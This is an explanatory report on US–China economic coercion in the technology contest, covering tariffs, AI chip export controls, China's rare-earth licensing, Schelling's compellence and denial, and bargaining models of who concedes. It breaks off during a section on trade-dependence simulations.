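# Economic coercion in US–China technology competition: concessions, Chinese policy and escalation risk

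## The instruments of economic pressure and the US–China disputes in which they are used

Economic coercion means threatening or imposing economic harm to make another state change its behaviour, and offering relief if it complies. The United States and China have used it against each other since 2018, in a contest over trade and advanced technology that now centres on the chips that run artificial intelligence. The US government mainly uses tariffs, export controls and blacklists. The Chinese government has responded with its own tariffs and blacklists, and with export controls on rare earths and other minerals whose supply China dominates.

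A government may withhold a technology simply to limit what a rival can do, whether or not the rival changes its behaviour. This is technology denial, and no promise from the target would end it. The same legal instrument can be used for coercion or denial, so the text of a rule seldom shows which one its makers intended.

### Tariffs

A tariff is a tax on imports. The importer pays it to its own country's customs service, so when an American retailer imports Chinese toys, the retailer pays the tariff, not the Chinese factory. The factory still loses revenue if the retailer orders less, insists on a lower price or starts buying from Vietnam.

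In July 2018 the first Trump administration put a 25% tariff on about $34 billion of Chinese goods, citing forced technology transfer and theft of intellectual property. It acted under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US Trade Representative investigate another country's unfair practices and tax its goods in response. China retaliated the same day by taxing a similar value of American goods. *Trump's Trade War Timeline* (Bown and Kolb 2018) traces the same sequence of legal rationale, tariff or quota, and retaliation through the trade disputes of those years.

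A tariff's legal basis matters because a court can overturn it. In 2025 the second Trump administration imposed tariffs by a quicker route, a 1977 emergency-powers statute that requires no trade investigation. The Supreme Court struck those tariffs down in February 2026. Sheppard's *Capacity For More Tariffs?* (2026) explains that Section 301 expressly authorises tariffs, while the emergency statute does not. The administration has since been rebuilding its tariffs under Section 301. China Briefing's running timeline, *US-China relations in the Trump 2.0 era* (2025), reports that a 12.5% duty on Chinese goods took effect on 24 July 2026. The Trade Representative justified the duty by citing China's failure to ban imports made with forced labour.

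On 25 November 2026 the Trade Representative proposed a further tariff over excess manufacturing capacity. The rate for most Chinese goods is 20%, but Kelley Drye's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Overcapacity Tariffs On 14 Of 16 Economies Investigated* (2026) notes that the 12.5% already in force counts towards it. The proposal would therefore add 7.5 percentage points to the tariff on a typical good, on top of any tariffs from the first Trump term that still apply. The rate could rise to 40% if China does not adequately address the American complaint. The proposal is a clear case of economic coercion because the size of the penalty depends on what China does next. Hearings open on 25 January 2027, and the tariff has no effective date yet.

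### AI chips and US export controls

Training a large AI model takes an enormous number of simple arithmetic operations, and AI chips are processors that carry out many of them at once. A developer with more or better chips can train stronger models, run more experiments and serve more users, and armed forces can use the same computing power. Nvidia, a Californian firm, designs most of the leading chips but owns no chip factories. TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and the South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung, with Micron of the United States, supply the fast memory that sits beside the processor. TSMC depends on a few equipment makers. ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns, while Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan build much of the other equipment.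 China has its own chip designers and factories, chiefly Huawei and SMIC, but they have had to work without ASML's most advanced machines. Several of the inputs to chipmaking are chokepoints, meaning they have so few suppliers that whoever controls them can cut others off.

An export control requires a licence before certain goods, software or know-how can leave a country or change hands abroad. In the United States, the exporter applies to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security and states what it wants to ship, to whom and for what use. Officials approve the application, refuse it or attach conditions. A refused licence stops the sale, whereas a tariff only makes it more expensive. Officials can also speed up or slow down approvals without changing the published rule, which makes licensing easy to adjust during a negotiation and hard for outsiders to follow.

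Most of these possibilities occurred with Nvidia's H20 chip within a few months. Nvidia had designed the H20 for Chinese customers, with performance low enough to stay under the existing limits. In April 2025 the US government told the company it would need a licence to ship the chip to China. In July the administration said it would grant licences. Just Security's *Export Controls and U.S. Trade Policy* recounts that observers saw this as a concession in return for Chinese minerals, but that Chinese officials replied that Washington had acted alone and that they had not asked for it. The administration then made the licences conditional on Nvidia paying the US government 15% of its revenue from the sales, and applied the same terms to Nvidia's competitor AMD.

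Unlike these product controls, the Entity List restricts exports according to who is buying. It names foreign organisations that the US government considers a threat to its national security or foreign policy, and anyone who wants to send them US goods or technology needs a licence, even for items that would not otherwise require one. The Commerce Department added Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and phones, in May 2019. According to Just Security, the stated reason was that Huawei had diverted US technology to Iran. Officials later stressed the danger that Chinese intelligence could place backdoors in the networks Huawei built. Suppliers could still apply for licences to sell to Huawei, but licensing officers began from a presumption of refusal. Google stopped supplying its apps for new Huawei phones, which hurt Huawei's phone sales outside China.

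Restrictions on a listed company traditionally applied only to that company, and some firms avoided them by trading through affiliates, as Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) describes. The affiliates rule of September 2025 extended the restrictions to any firm at least half owned by listed companies. The rule adds their stakes together, so it covers a firm that is 30% owned by one listed company and 20% owned by another. The US government suspended the rule after only about six weeks, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension through 10 January 2027.

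News reports often confuse the Entity List with other American blacklists. The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies shuts firms out of US defence contracts but does not block exports to them. The Pentagon added 188 names to that list in June 2026, including Alibaba and BYD. The Department of Homeland Security's forced-labour list bars imports from the firms on it.

The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods that foreign factories make with specified US technology or software, or with equipment that itself derives from such technology. It can therefore cover a chip shipped from a factory in Taiwan to a customer in China, which the measures described above would not. After the United States added Huawei to its Entity List in 2019, the company could still have TSMC make chips to its designs, because the chips were not American and did not pass through the United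 States. In May 2020 the Commerce Department rewrote the rule so that a foreign manufacturer using American chipmaking equipment needed a US licence to supply Huawei with chips Huawei had designed. TSMC's plants could not run without such equipment, so the company took no new orders from Huawei and made its last shipments in September 2020. By then the Commerce Department had widened the rule to cover chips designed by other firms.

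The American government could thus stop a Taiwanese company from selling to a Chinese one, because a manufacturer that defied the rule would risk penalties and the loss of its own American supplies. The chip controls of October 2022 applied the same technique to all of China, for advanced AI chips and for chips bound for Chinese supercomputers.

Chinese companies can also rent computing power from data centres abroad, without importing chips. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department targeted this practice with a rule that requires licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

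### Rare earths and China's export licences

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals. Most are not especially rare in the ground, but they occur in low concentrations and are hard to separate because their chemistry is similar. The strongest permanent magnets contain neodymium and praseodymium, and small additions of dysprosium or terbium keep them working at high temperatures. These magnets are used in electric cars, wind turbines, industrial robots, guided missiles and fighter aircraft. Cerium compounds polish the silicon wafers used to make chips, and yttrium protects the hot parts of jet engines. In 2024 China mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths and refined 91% of them, according to International Energy Agency figures in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, and its share of finished permanent magnets was even higher. China's larger share of refining matters because a new mine in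 Australia or California does little for a magnet maker if the mine's ore has to go to China for refining.

A Chinese company that wants to export a controlled mineral must get approval from the Ministry of Commerce, and its application must identify the foreign user and the intended use. In April 2025 the ministry extended this requirement to seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and to magnets that contain them. A motor factory in Ohio could then receive dysprosium magnets from China only if the ministry had approved the sale. The requirement applied to every destination, so sales to European and Japanese factories needed the same approval. Slow processing of applications was enough to cause shortages, even without refusals.

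China has also imposed harsher measures on the United States alone. In December 2024 it banned exports to the US of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, which are used in semiconductors and weapons but are not rare earths. The US broadcaster VOA reports that China has suspended this ban until 27 January 2027, but that a separate ban on sales to US military users remains in force.

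How much of the system remains is disputed. The Chinese government agreed in the autumn of 2025 to issue general licences, which let approved customers receive repeated shipments without a new application each time. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) described this as the "de facto removal" of controls dating back to 2023. Bonnie Glaser, a China specialist at the German Marshall Fund, told VOA that China had suspended restrictions specific to the United States but kept the export-control regime itself. Glaser's reading fits the Chinese announcements better, because a ministry that renews a suspension for two months at a time can still let it lapse.

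China has built counterparts to the other American instruments too. Its export control list works much like the Entity List. In April 2025 China used it to bar Chinese exporters from selling dual-use items (goods with both civilian and military uses) to 16 US organisations. Exporters may apply for licences while that measure is suspended, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). In October 2025 the ministry announced rare-earth controls that would have covered goods made outside China, as the foreign direct product rule covers goods made outside the United States.

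### Chronology, 2018 to December 2026

- July 2018: The United States imposes its first Section 301 tariffs on Chinese goods, and China retaliates.
- May 2019: The Commerce Department puts Huawei on the Entity List.
- January 2020: The two governments sign the Phase One trade agreement, in which China promises to buy more American goods.
- October 2022: The United States restricts exports to China of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment, citing their military use.
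- December 2024: The United States tightens its chip controls, and China bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US.
- April 2025: Both countries raise tariffs above 100%, and China puts seven rare earths under licence.
- May 2025: Negotiators in Geneva agree to bring the tariffs down while talks continue.
- September–October 2025: The US issues the affiliates rule, China widens its rare-earth controls, and President Trump threatens an extra 100% tariff.
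- 30 October 2025: Trump and President Xi Jinping agree a one-year truce in Busan, South Korea; average US tariffs on Chinese goods fall from 57% to 47%, Fortune (2025) reports.
- February 2026: The Supreme Court strikes down Trump's emergency tariffs.
- 14–15 May 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Beijing and create a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, but do not extend the truce.
- June–August 2026: The US blacklists more Chinese firms and bans new foreign-made robots; China blacklists US firms and stops drone exports to the US.
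- 24 September 2026: Xi visits Washington, and the two governments extend the truce by two months, according to The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026).
- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen, on the day the US rule on chips in overseas data centres takes effect.
- December 2026: The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami, with the truce due to expire on 10 January 2027.

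In this report, a truce is a time-limited suspension of measures that leaves the underlying dispute unsettled, as the Busan agreement does. Each government still objects to the instrument that hurts it most. The Lowy Institute lists China's mineral restrictions first among American concerns, and it lists US trade policy and semiconductor controls as Chinese concerns.

The record since 2018 raises three questions about such pressure. Does it win concessions, meaning policy changes that the target would not have made without it? Do the settlements that follow last? Does the pressure lead to escalation, either economic, as each side adopts harsher measures, or military, if one side threatens or uses force?

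## Coercion, denial and revenue: three aims of US technology restrictions

American officials have used technology restrictions to change what the Chinese government does, to limit what China can build however its government behaves and, since 2025, to raise money from chip sales. Each aim needs its own measure of success, and failure to win a concession counts against a restriction only if officials wanted one. The aims can also conflict.

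### Compellence, deterrence and denial

Much of the vocabulary comes from Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied threats and bargaining during the Cold War. *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, distinguishes coercion from brute force. An army that storms a hill uses brute force, and if it is strong enough, it succeeds whatever the defenders want. Shelling a town until the mayor surrenders is coercion, because the mayor can end the shelling by giving in. Schelling also used the example of jail, which keeps criminals off the streets if the state catches many of them, but works as a threat if few people have to go there.

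In *The Art of Commitment*, the book's next chapter, Schelling distinguishes two kinds of coercive threat. Deterrence is a threat meant to stop an opponent from starting something, while "compellence", a word he coined, is a threat meant to make the opponent do something or stop doing it. The Chinese government would be using deterrence if it threatened to cut off rare earths in response to a new US chip control, and compellence if it cut them off until Washington removed an existing control.

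Compellence is usually harder than deterrence. A government that deters can state its threat and wait indefinitely. One that compels has to move first, set a deadline and keep up the pressure, despite the harm to itself, until the other side acts. A demand to "go back" is also harder to define than one to "stay where you are", because it must specify how far. Both deterrence and compellence require an assurance that the punishment will stop, or never come, if the target complies. Schelling held that the coercer must be able to halt or reverse a compellent action, since otherwise the target has no reason to give way.

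Technology denial is closer to brute force. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, the political scientist Robert Pape (1997) made a similar distinction within economic policy between sanctions, which seek to change a government's political conduct, and economic warfare, which seeks to weaken the target's economy and so its armed forces. A strategic embargo is a narrower form of economic warfare that withholds particular goods to prevent or delay military improvements. Pape measured the pressure of sanctions by the target's lost national income, and that of economic warfare by the change in its military production.

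Denial may still influence a rival's decisions in the long run, because a government whose forces lack certain weapons may decide against a war it would otherwise have fought. Emily Kilcrease, a former US trade official now at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counts this among the purposes of such controls. In *Hit It with Your Best Shot* (2026), she describes them as an attempt to narrow an adversary's military options long before a crisis. But the controls are not a threat in Schelling's sense, because nobody offers the adversary the technology in return for keeping the peace.

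Even specialists mix these terms up. *Coercion Theory* (2020) reports that a draft of US military doctrine used "compellence" for what Schelling called brute force.

In most cases, a measure is coercive if the government imposing it demands something of the target and would lift the measure if the target complied. If the government demands nothing and would not lift the measure in exchange for concessions, the measure is denial. A demand with no prospect of relief amounts to punishment, or to coercion so badly designed that the target gains nothing by complying. These distinctions depend on intentions, which officials can conceal or change, so the measures a government has lifted, and what it received in return, are better evidence than its speeches.

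### The chip controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department issued two rules, and the test gives a different result for each. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) summarises both.

The better-known rule restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, parts for supercomputers and equipment for making advanced chips. For processors, the equipment controls covered manufacturing processes of 14 or 16 nanometres and below (smaller numbers are more advanced). Memory chips had separate thresholds. Licensing officers were to presume refusal if a Chinese company owned the factory, but to decide case by case if a multinational did. Americans also needed a licence to help such factories develop or produce chips. The bureau justified the rule by citing Chinese weapons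 development, military decision-making and human rights abuses. It made no demands of the Chinese government and named no conduct that would lead it to withdraw the rule.

The companion rule concerned inspections, in which American officials visit foreign buyers to check that they are using controlled goods as declared. In China, the officials need the government's cooperation. Under the new policy, a company would go on a warning list, the Unverified List, if its government had not allowed a check within 60 days of the request. After another 60 days without cooperation, the bureau would begin moving the company to the Entity List. The bureau added 31 organisations to the warning list that day and removed nine that had met its requirements. This was compellence on a small scale, with a clear demand, a deadline and relief for those who complied.

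Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had explained the thinking behind the chip controls three weeks earlier, in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies Project Global Emerging Technologies Summit* (2022). The United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies, but Sullivan said it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced processors and memory chips. China could have met a demand to stop a particular practice, but it could have satisfied this aim only by ceasing to compete in those technologies.

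In that speech, Sullivan also praised the export controls on Russia as a way to "impose costs on adversaries". He did not say what Russia could do to get the controls lifted, though the phrase sounds coercive. He described the damage to Russia's military equipment and, over time, to its strength on the battlefield.

The officials who designed the chip controls had several reasons for refusing to negotiate over them. According to Kilcrease, senior Biden officials did not believe that US policy could change China, and they did not expect controls to make its government stop seeking military advantage. On that view, the United States had nothing to gain by offering to relax the controls. A Chinese promise to use the chips only for civilian purposes would also have meant little to these officials, because China's policy of "military-civil fusion" aimed to remove the barriers between commercial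 research and the defence industry. Just Security concludes that the United States could not slow China's military modernisation without also slowing its civilian technology.

Officials also had to persuade allies that security was the real motive. They described their policy as a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few sensitive technologies and ordinary trade in everything else. Allies would have found that description hard to believe if officials had offered to relax the controls in exchange for soybean purchases.

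CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* says that Beijing saw the US rules as economic coercion, intended to hobble China's technological rise rather than to meet an imminent military threat. By the two-question test, "coercion" is the wrong word, since no Chinese concession would have brought relief. The complaint that the rules were meant to hobble China is harder to dismiss. Kilcrease observes that the "small yard" of restricted technologies included ones China had made its priorities and some of those likely to matter most commercially. The restrictions also kept growing. By CSIS's count, the United States added an average of 50 Chinese companies a year to the Entity List from 2019 to 2022, then 154 in 2023 and 264 in 2024, although it listed many of them for helping Russia evade export controls. A Chinese AI company that cannot buy chips suffers the same loss whether or not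 US officials wanted a concession.

The policy was coercive, but much of the coercion fell on American allies. The United States wanted the Dutch government to adopt export controls comparable to its own, and the Bureau of Industry and Security claimed authority over lithography machines made by the Dutch firm ASML until it did. The policy therefore combined denial towards China with compellence towards the Netherlands.

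### Selling the chips for a share of the price

The second Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, then allowed them that summer in return for 15% of the revenue. Sarah Bauerle Danzman (2026) writes in *A Strategy of Extraction* that President Trump first asked for 20% and came down after negotiating with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

The test gives an odd result here because there was a demand, and meeting it brought relief, but the party that had to pay was an American company. China's part in the reversal is disputed. CSIS includes licensed H20 sales in the exchange of June 2025, in which China agreed to issue rare-earth licences. Chinese officials have denied asking for the chip, though they would have had a motive to deny it, since their government wants Chinese firms to buy Chinese processors. Kilcrease leans against the CSIS account,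 judging that most American reversals so far have been unilateral decisions made to satisfy interests at home. If this was one of them, the United States relaxed a control without obtaining anything from China in return.

The arrangement also has legal problems. Just Security points out that the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 bars the government from charging to process licences. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent nevertheless expressed interest in extending the model to other companies.

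In December 2025 the administration approved sales of the H200, a considerably more capable Nvidia chip, for a 25% share. The Bureau of Industry and Security put the change into its rules in January 2026, replacing the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Esposito and Sergi (2026), in *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*, list the conditions:

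- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export.
- Shipments to China may not exceed half the volume Nvidia sells to American customers.
- Each shipment carries a 25% tariff, payable to the US Treasury.

The testing requirement may also help the government raise revenue. Chips made in Taiwan become imports when they reach an American laboratory, so the government can tax them on entry. An import tax looks easier to defend than an export tax.

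Trump gave revenue as his reason, saying the United States was "getting 25% of the chips, in terms of the dollar value". For strategic reasons, his administration also wanted to keep China "addicted" to American technology, so that Chinese developers would keep building their systems around Nvidia's products. Sales to China also help pay for American research, and the US industry's trade association says China provides nearly a third of the sector's revenue. Kilcrease doubts this money is decisive, because worldwide demand for AI has kept the companies' research budgets healthy without it.

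Opponents argue that giving the Treasury a quarter of the price does not make a chip any less useful to China's military. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told Congress that H200 sales would "supercharge Beijing's military modernization", from nuclear weapons design to autonomous drones. The cap on volume limits both the danger and the revenue. Huang has estimated that the Chinese market could be worth $50 billion a year, a quarter of which would be $12.5 billion. The amount the Treasury collects depends partly on the Chinese government, which has discouraged its companies from buying.

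### Whether to bargain with export controls

In spring 2025 the United States imposed some export controls mainly to trade them away. Shortly before talks with China in June, it restricted exports of chip-design software and ethane, a raw material for plastics. Just Security notes that ethane is widely available from other suppliers and has no close link to military production. China then promised to resume more regular mineral exports, and the United States withdrew the new restrictions.

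CSIS argues that such trades damage the whole system of controls. Once a government has traded one "non-negotiable" control for an economic concession, its rivals have reason to ask for another, and its allies have reason to doubt that security was ever the motive. Allied governments also risk stopping their own companies from selling to China, only for Washington to change course and let American companies back in. Foreign customers learn that they can lose their supplies during a negotiation between other parties, so they start designing products without American parts.

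The Netherlands tightened its equipment controls again in April 2025, although Chinese customers account for nearly 30% of ASML's sales. Bauerle Danzman asks why the Dutch or the Japanese should keep giving up Chinese business for a policy that Washington itself undermines with revenue-sharing deals. The forecast loss of allied support is plausible, but neither she nor CSIS names an ally that has dropped a control because of the H20 or H200 decisions.

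CSIS overstates its case when it says that the United States never used export controls as bargaining chips in the past and adjusted them only for security reasons, such as a change in an adversary's behaviour. Easing controls when an adversary behaves better is itself a reward. Kilcrease's history of the Cold War has several examples. Washington relaxed controls on the Soviet Union during the détente of the 1970s and restored them after the invasion of Afghanistan. It also eased controls on China as relations improved and tightened them after the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989. The Soviet and Chinese governments could see that their conduct affected what they could buy, even though these were not item-by-item trades.

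The argument for bargaining follows from Schelling's point about inducement. If the United States will never lift a control, China gains nothing by offering something for it. The control may still be worth keeping, but only for its effect on Chinese capabilities, since it cannot help American negotiators obtain rare earths or other concessions. The exchange of June 2025 shows that the United States can obtain concessions by easing controls. But the United States gained little on that occasion, because China released minerals that it had begun to restrict only two months earlier.

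Both arguments can be right about different controls. Just Security recommends that the government separate "foundational" controls, which protect long-term security and are not negotiable, from "transactional" ones, which it imposes for leverage and can trade. It is hard to convince other governments that this division is real. Limits on AI chips looked foundational under Biden, but within a year of his leaving office, his successor had set a price for allowing exports of two of the chips they covered.

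Some members of Congress want to write the division into law, because it is easy to erase while it depends on one president's word. The AI Overwatch Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in January 2026, would give Congress 30 days to block a licence for advanced AI chips and would require refusal for any chip more powerful than the H200. Another bill, the SAFE Chips Act, would freeze existing chip restrictions for 30 months. Such laws would make denial more dependable because a president could no longer use the chips to bargain. Bauerle Danzman argues that the opposite is happening inside the Commerce Department, where the administration has weakened the offices that write and enforce technology rules because formal commitments would restrict its freedom to make deals.

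### When one measure serves several aims

Denial requires that few advanced chips reach China, while raising revenue depends on Nvidia selling many there. Coercion requires withholding chips and releasing them when the Chinese government does as asked. An official deciding on an H200 licence cannot serve all three aims. Refusing the licence costs the Treasury a quarter of the sale price, and granting it routinely gives away leverage that negotiators might have used.

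Mixed aims caused trouble long before the contest with China. In 1981 the Reagan administration restricted exports of oil and gas equipment for a pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. It presented the measure as a response to martial law in Poland, but it also wanted to keep Western Europe from relying more on Soviet energy. European governments objected to the policy and to its application to their own companies, and many told them to disobey. Washington eventually backed down. Kilcrease finds that the restrictions had little noticeable effect on either Poland or the pipeline.

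The aims were similarly unclear in the Huawei case. The 2019 decision to put the company on the Entity List could be read as a penalty for breaking sanctions on Iran, an attempt to slow its advance in 5G mobile networks, or an attempt to destroy it. The Commerce Department kept licensing less sensitive sales, which makes sense if the aim was to slow Huawei down but not if it was to destroy the company. Kilcrease rates the campaign against Chinese telecoms firms as only a mixed success, and says its unclear goals made it hard to judge the results and to win over allies. She rates the AI chip controls a success so far, but she is judging them as denial, by whether they have slowed China down. The same controls would look like a failure if their purpose had been to win concessions.

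The purpose of a measure can also change after it takes effect. The affiliates rule of September 2025 began as a denial measure that could have covered more than 20,000 Chinese organisations. Within weeks, the United States suspended it to obtain relief from China's new rare-earth controls. While the suspension lasts, subsidiaries of blacklisted companies can keep buying technology that their parent companies cannot.

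## How dependence on a rival becomes bargaining power

Two countries can both profit from trading with each other but depend on that trade to very different degrees. The less dependent country has leverage because losing the trade would hurt it less. The economist Albert Hirschman set out this argument in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Later economists turned it into formulas for predicting which side should give way, and by how much.

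### From Hirschman to weaponised interdependence

Hirschman wanted to explain how Nazi Germany had gained power over its neighbours before the war. As Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026) recall in *Economic Power in International Trade*, Germany built up trade with the farming countries of south-eastern Europe until they relied on it to buy their produce and supply their industrial goods. Germany divided its own trade among several of them, so it could have replaced any one of them, while each would have suffered badly from a break with Germany.

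Adam Smith saw the danger of such dependence but expected free trade to remove it by spreading commerce over many small channels. Hirschman was less confident. *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) recounts that Hirschman devised an index of how concentrated a country's trade was. Economists still use it, though mostly to measure whether a few firms dominate a market. Hirschman also saw a defensive use for trade, which he called the "supply effect". An essay on the New Zealand site interest.co.nz describes this as building up stocks and shifting purchases towards reliable partners, and cites today's stockpiling of rare earths as an example.

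Hirschman mostly compared pairs of trading partners. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman looked at whole networks in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Payments, data and components tend to pass through a few hubs, and a government with legal authority over a hub can monitor what passes through it (their "panopticon effect") or shut others out (their "chokepoint effect"). A government can therefore coerce a country it trades little with. The foreign direct product rule, which cut Huawei off from TSMC, relies on such a chokepoint.

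### What makes an input a chokepoint

An input is a chokepoint if one country, or a group of countries acting together, controls most of the supply, buyers have no good substitute, and a replacement would take longer to arrive than buyers can wait. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) defines the term by concentration and substitutability. Time belongs in the definition too, because a large economy can replace almost anything given enough years and money.

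In their 2025 paper, Clayton and colleagues give a formula for the damage from a cut-off:

loss = β × ln(1 / (1 − Ω)) / (σ − 1)

Here Ω is the share of the target's spending on inputs that goes to the goods it would lose. The elasticity σ measures how easily its producers can switch to other inputs, β describes how output grows as they use more inputs, and ln is the natural logarithm. The formula applies when σ is above 1, because at 1 or below, losing a single input stops production. Raising σ from 2 to 3 halves the loss.

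If the inputs are rival suppliers' versions of one product, Ω is the coercer's market share. The logarithm is about 3.0 when that share is 95%, 1.9 when it is 85% and 0.7 when it is 50%. The coercer therefore loses almost as much power when its share falls from 95% to 85% as when it falls from 85% to 50%.

Russia's preparations for sanctions show the same pattern. The United States and its partners had supplied 94% of Russia's imported financial services, and Russia cut that share to 84% before it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Clayton, Coppola and colleagues (2025), in *Geoeconomic Pressure*, estimate that this roughly halved those countries' financial power over Russia.

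An alternative supplier can weaken a chokepoint long before it rivals the dominant supplier. Clayton and colleagues judge that a medium-sized economy can withstand much of the pressure if an alternative supplier has 10% of the market. The United States and China would each need a larger alternative, since a small supplier could not meet all of their demand.

### What each side should concede

Kranz (2026), in *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security*, gives a simple formula for the outcome of a coercive negotiation:

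concession = ½ × (target's loss − coercer's loss)

Suppose that without a deal the target would lose T and the coercer would lose C, and that the target offers a concession worth x to the coercer. With the deal, the target avoids losing T but gives up x, so it gains T − x. The coercer avoids losing C and receives x, so it gains C + x. Kranz uses the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule in game theory that sets x to maximize the product of the two gains. Here the product is largest when the two gains are equal, and solving T − x = C + x gives the formula x = (T − C)/2.

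In an invented example, China would lose 10 from a breakdown and the United States would lose 6. China therefore concedes 2, which leaves each side 8 better off than without a deal. If China can also cut off a mineral, raising the American loss to 14, the United States concedes 2 instead, even though China would still lose 10.

The other rows of the table each change one thing about the mineral cut-off.

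| Situation (invented numbers) | China's loss | US loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US pressure alone | 10 | 6 | China concedes 2 |
| China cuts off a mineral | 10 | 14 | US concedes 2 |
| US stockpile covers half of the added loss | 10 | 10 | Neither concedes |
| China finds substitutes for some US technology | 6 | 14 | US concedes 4 |
| US public tolerates most of the shortage | 10 | 8 | China concedes 1 |

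A stockpile helps only while it lasts. If American factories hold six months' supply of a metal and a new refinery takes two years to start producing, they still face 18 months of shortage. If the supplier's negotiators know this, they can wait for the stock to run out. A substitute weakens the supplier's bargaining position for longer, provided it is good enough and there is enough of it.

Kranz represents tolerance of pain as a social norm against giving in to coercion. If a country normally uses 100 units of a material and would have 70 in a crisis, it would be short by 30. But if the public accepts a cut of 20 in order to stand firm, only the remaining 10 puts pressure on the government. The losses in the formula are political, so they can differ greatly from the money involved. For example, a magnet worth a few dollars matters a great deal if a car factory cannot run without it.

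A harsher measure therefore improves a government's position only if it hurts the other side more than it hurts its own. A tariff that adds 5 to each side's loss makes a breakdown more damaging to both but doesn't change the concession. The formula also assumes that both governments know the two losses and that a deal ends the crisis at once. In practice, each has reason to exaggerate its stocks and its patience, so they may disagree about who should concede.

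### Whom to threaten

In *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (2026), Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger base their analysis on a "participation constraint", meaning that a target complies only if complying leaves it no worse off than refusing and being punished. The coercer can ease this constraint by making refusal worse for the target or compliance better. It can also threaten several relationships at once, for instance by threatening to withhold both chips and access to dollar payments.

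"A Framework for Geoeconomics" distinguishes two kinds of power. Micro-power is the largest cost a target will accept before it refuses the coercer's demands. Macro-power is the value to the coercer of what targets do in response, including the effects on others. When the United States pressed European firms to stop using Huawei's network equipment, each firm that stopped made the equipment less attractive elsewhere, even in countries Washington could not pressure directly.

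A coercer can often threaten either firms or their government. For instance, the United States could press either ASML or the Dutch government over lithography machines. In *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) ask which kind of threat works better.

Suppose, in another invented example, that Washington wants a small country to give up Huawei equipment, which only its telecoms firms use. Without American inputs, those firms would lose 4 and the country's carmakers would lose 10. Giving up Huawei would cost the telecoms firms 8, so they would rather lose their American inputs than comply fully. But cutting off the whole country would cost it 14, so its government does better to order the telecoms firms to comply, at a cost of 8. By targeting the government, Washington can use its power over carmakers to change what telecoms firms do.

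Network effects can make firms the better target instead. Suppose Huawei equipment becomes less useful as other firms abandon it, so that the last firms to do so give up only 3. Each firm now complies to avoid losing 4, although the sector as a whole still gives up 8, all of which a government would have counted. Washington could also demand further payments or favours worth up to 11 from the firms, including 10 from the carmakers, compared with 6 from the government. In the model, the coercer therefore does better by targeting firms when network effects are strong or when it already has ample power over the firms whose behaviour it wants to change. It does better by targeting the government when most of its power is over other industries or when it cares a great deal about stopping the activity.

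The target in this model is a small economy that takes world prices as given, so it represents China poorly. The coercer can sell its goods elsewhere at the same price, so it loses nothing by carrying out its threat and can demand concessions worth almost as much as the target would lose if it did. American chipmakers could not replace their Chinese customers so easily. The model also assumes that a government does nothing when the coercer threatens its firms. Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes defences prepared in advance. The Chinese government can prepare, retaliate and punish its own firms for complying with American demands.

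*The Great Game* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models the United States and China as rival powers that trade with each other while competing for influence over third countries. A third country is harder to coerce with the threat of losing American technology if it could use Chinese technology instead. Selling chips to China earns American firms money, but it also improves the Chinese AI products that such a country could turn to. In the model, each power tries to contain the other when their products are close substitutes, and concentrates on profitable trade when they are not.

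This gives the United States a reason to restrict chip sales even if China never concedes anything, and such restrictions are a form of denial. But the two powers in the model make demands only of third countries. Kranz's formula is simpler but better suited to negotiations between Washington and Beijing, because it includes both sides' losses.

### Measuring dependence across 80 economies

Bhattathiripad and Veetil, economists at the Indian Institute of Management Kozhikode, find that China has more to lose than the United States from a break in trade, but that this has almost nothing to do with the US trade deficit, the reason many people would give. They used a table of world trade in 2022 that records what 50 industries in each of 80 economies buy from one another. For each of the 3,160 pairs, they simulated a near-total break in trade and calculated the short-run fall in each side's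 output, including goods that other firms use as inputs.

In the simulation, a break removes 90% of the trade between the two countries. Firms then look for other partners and recover 70% of the lost trade, while prices stay fixed. A factory that runs short of one input cannot replace it with another, so its customers run short too.

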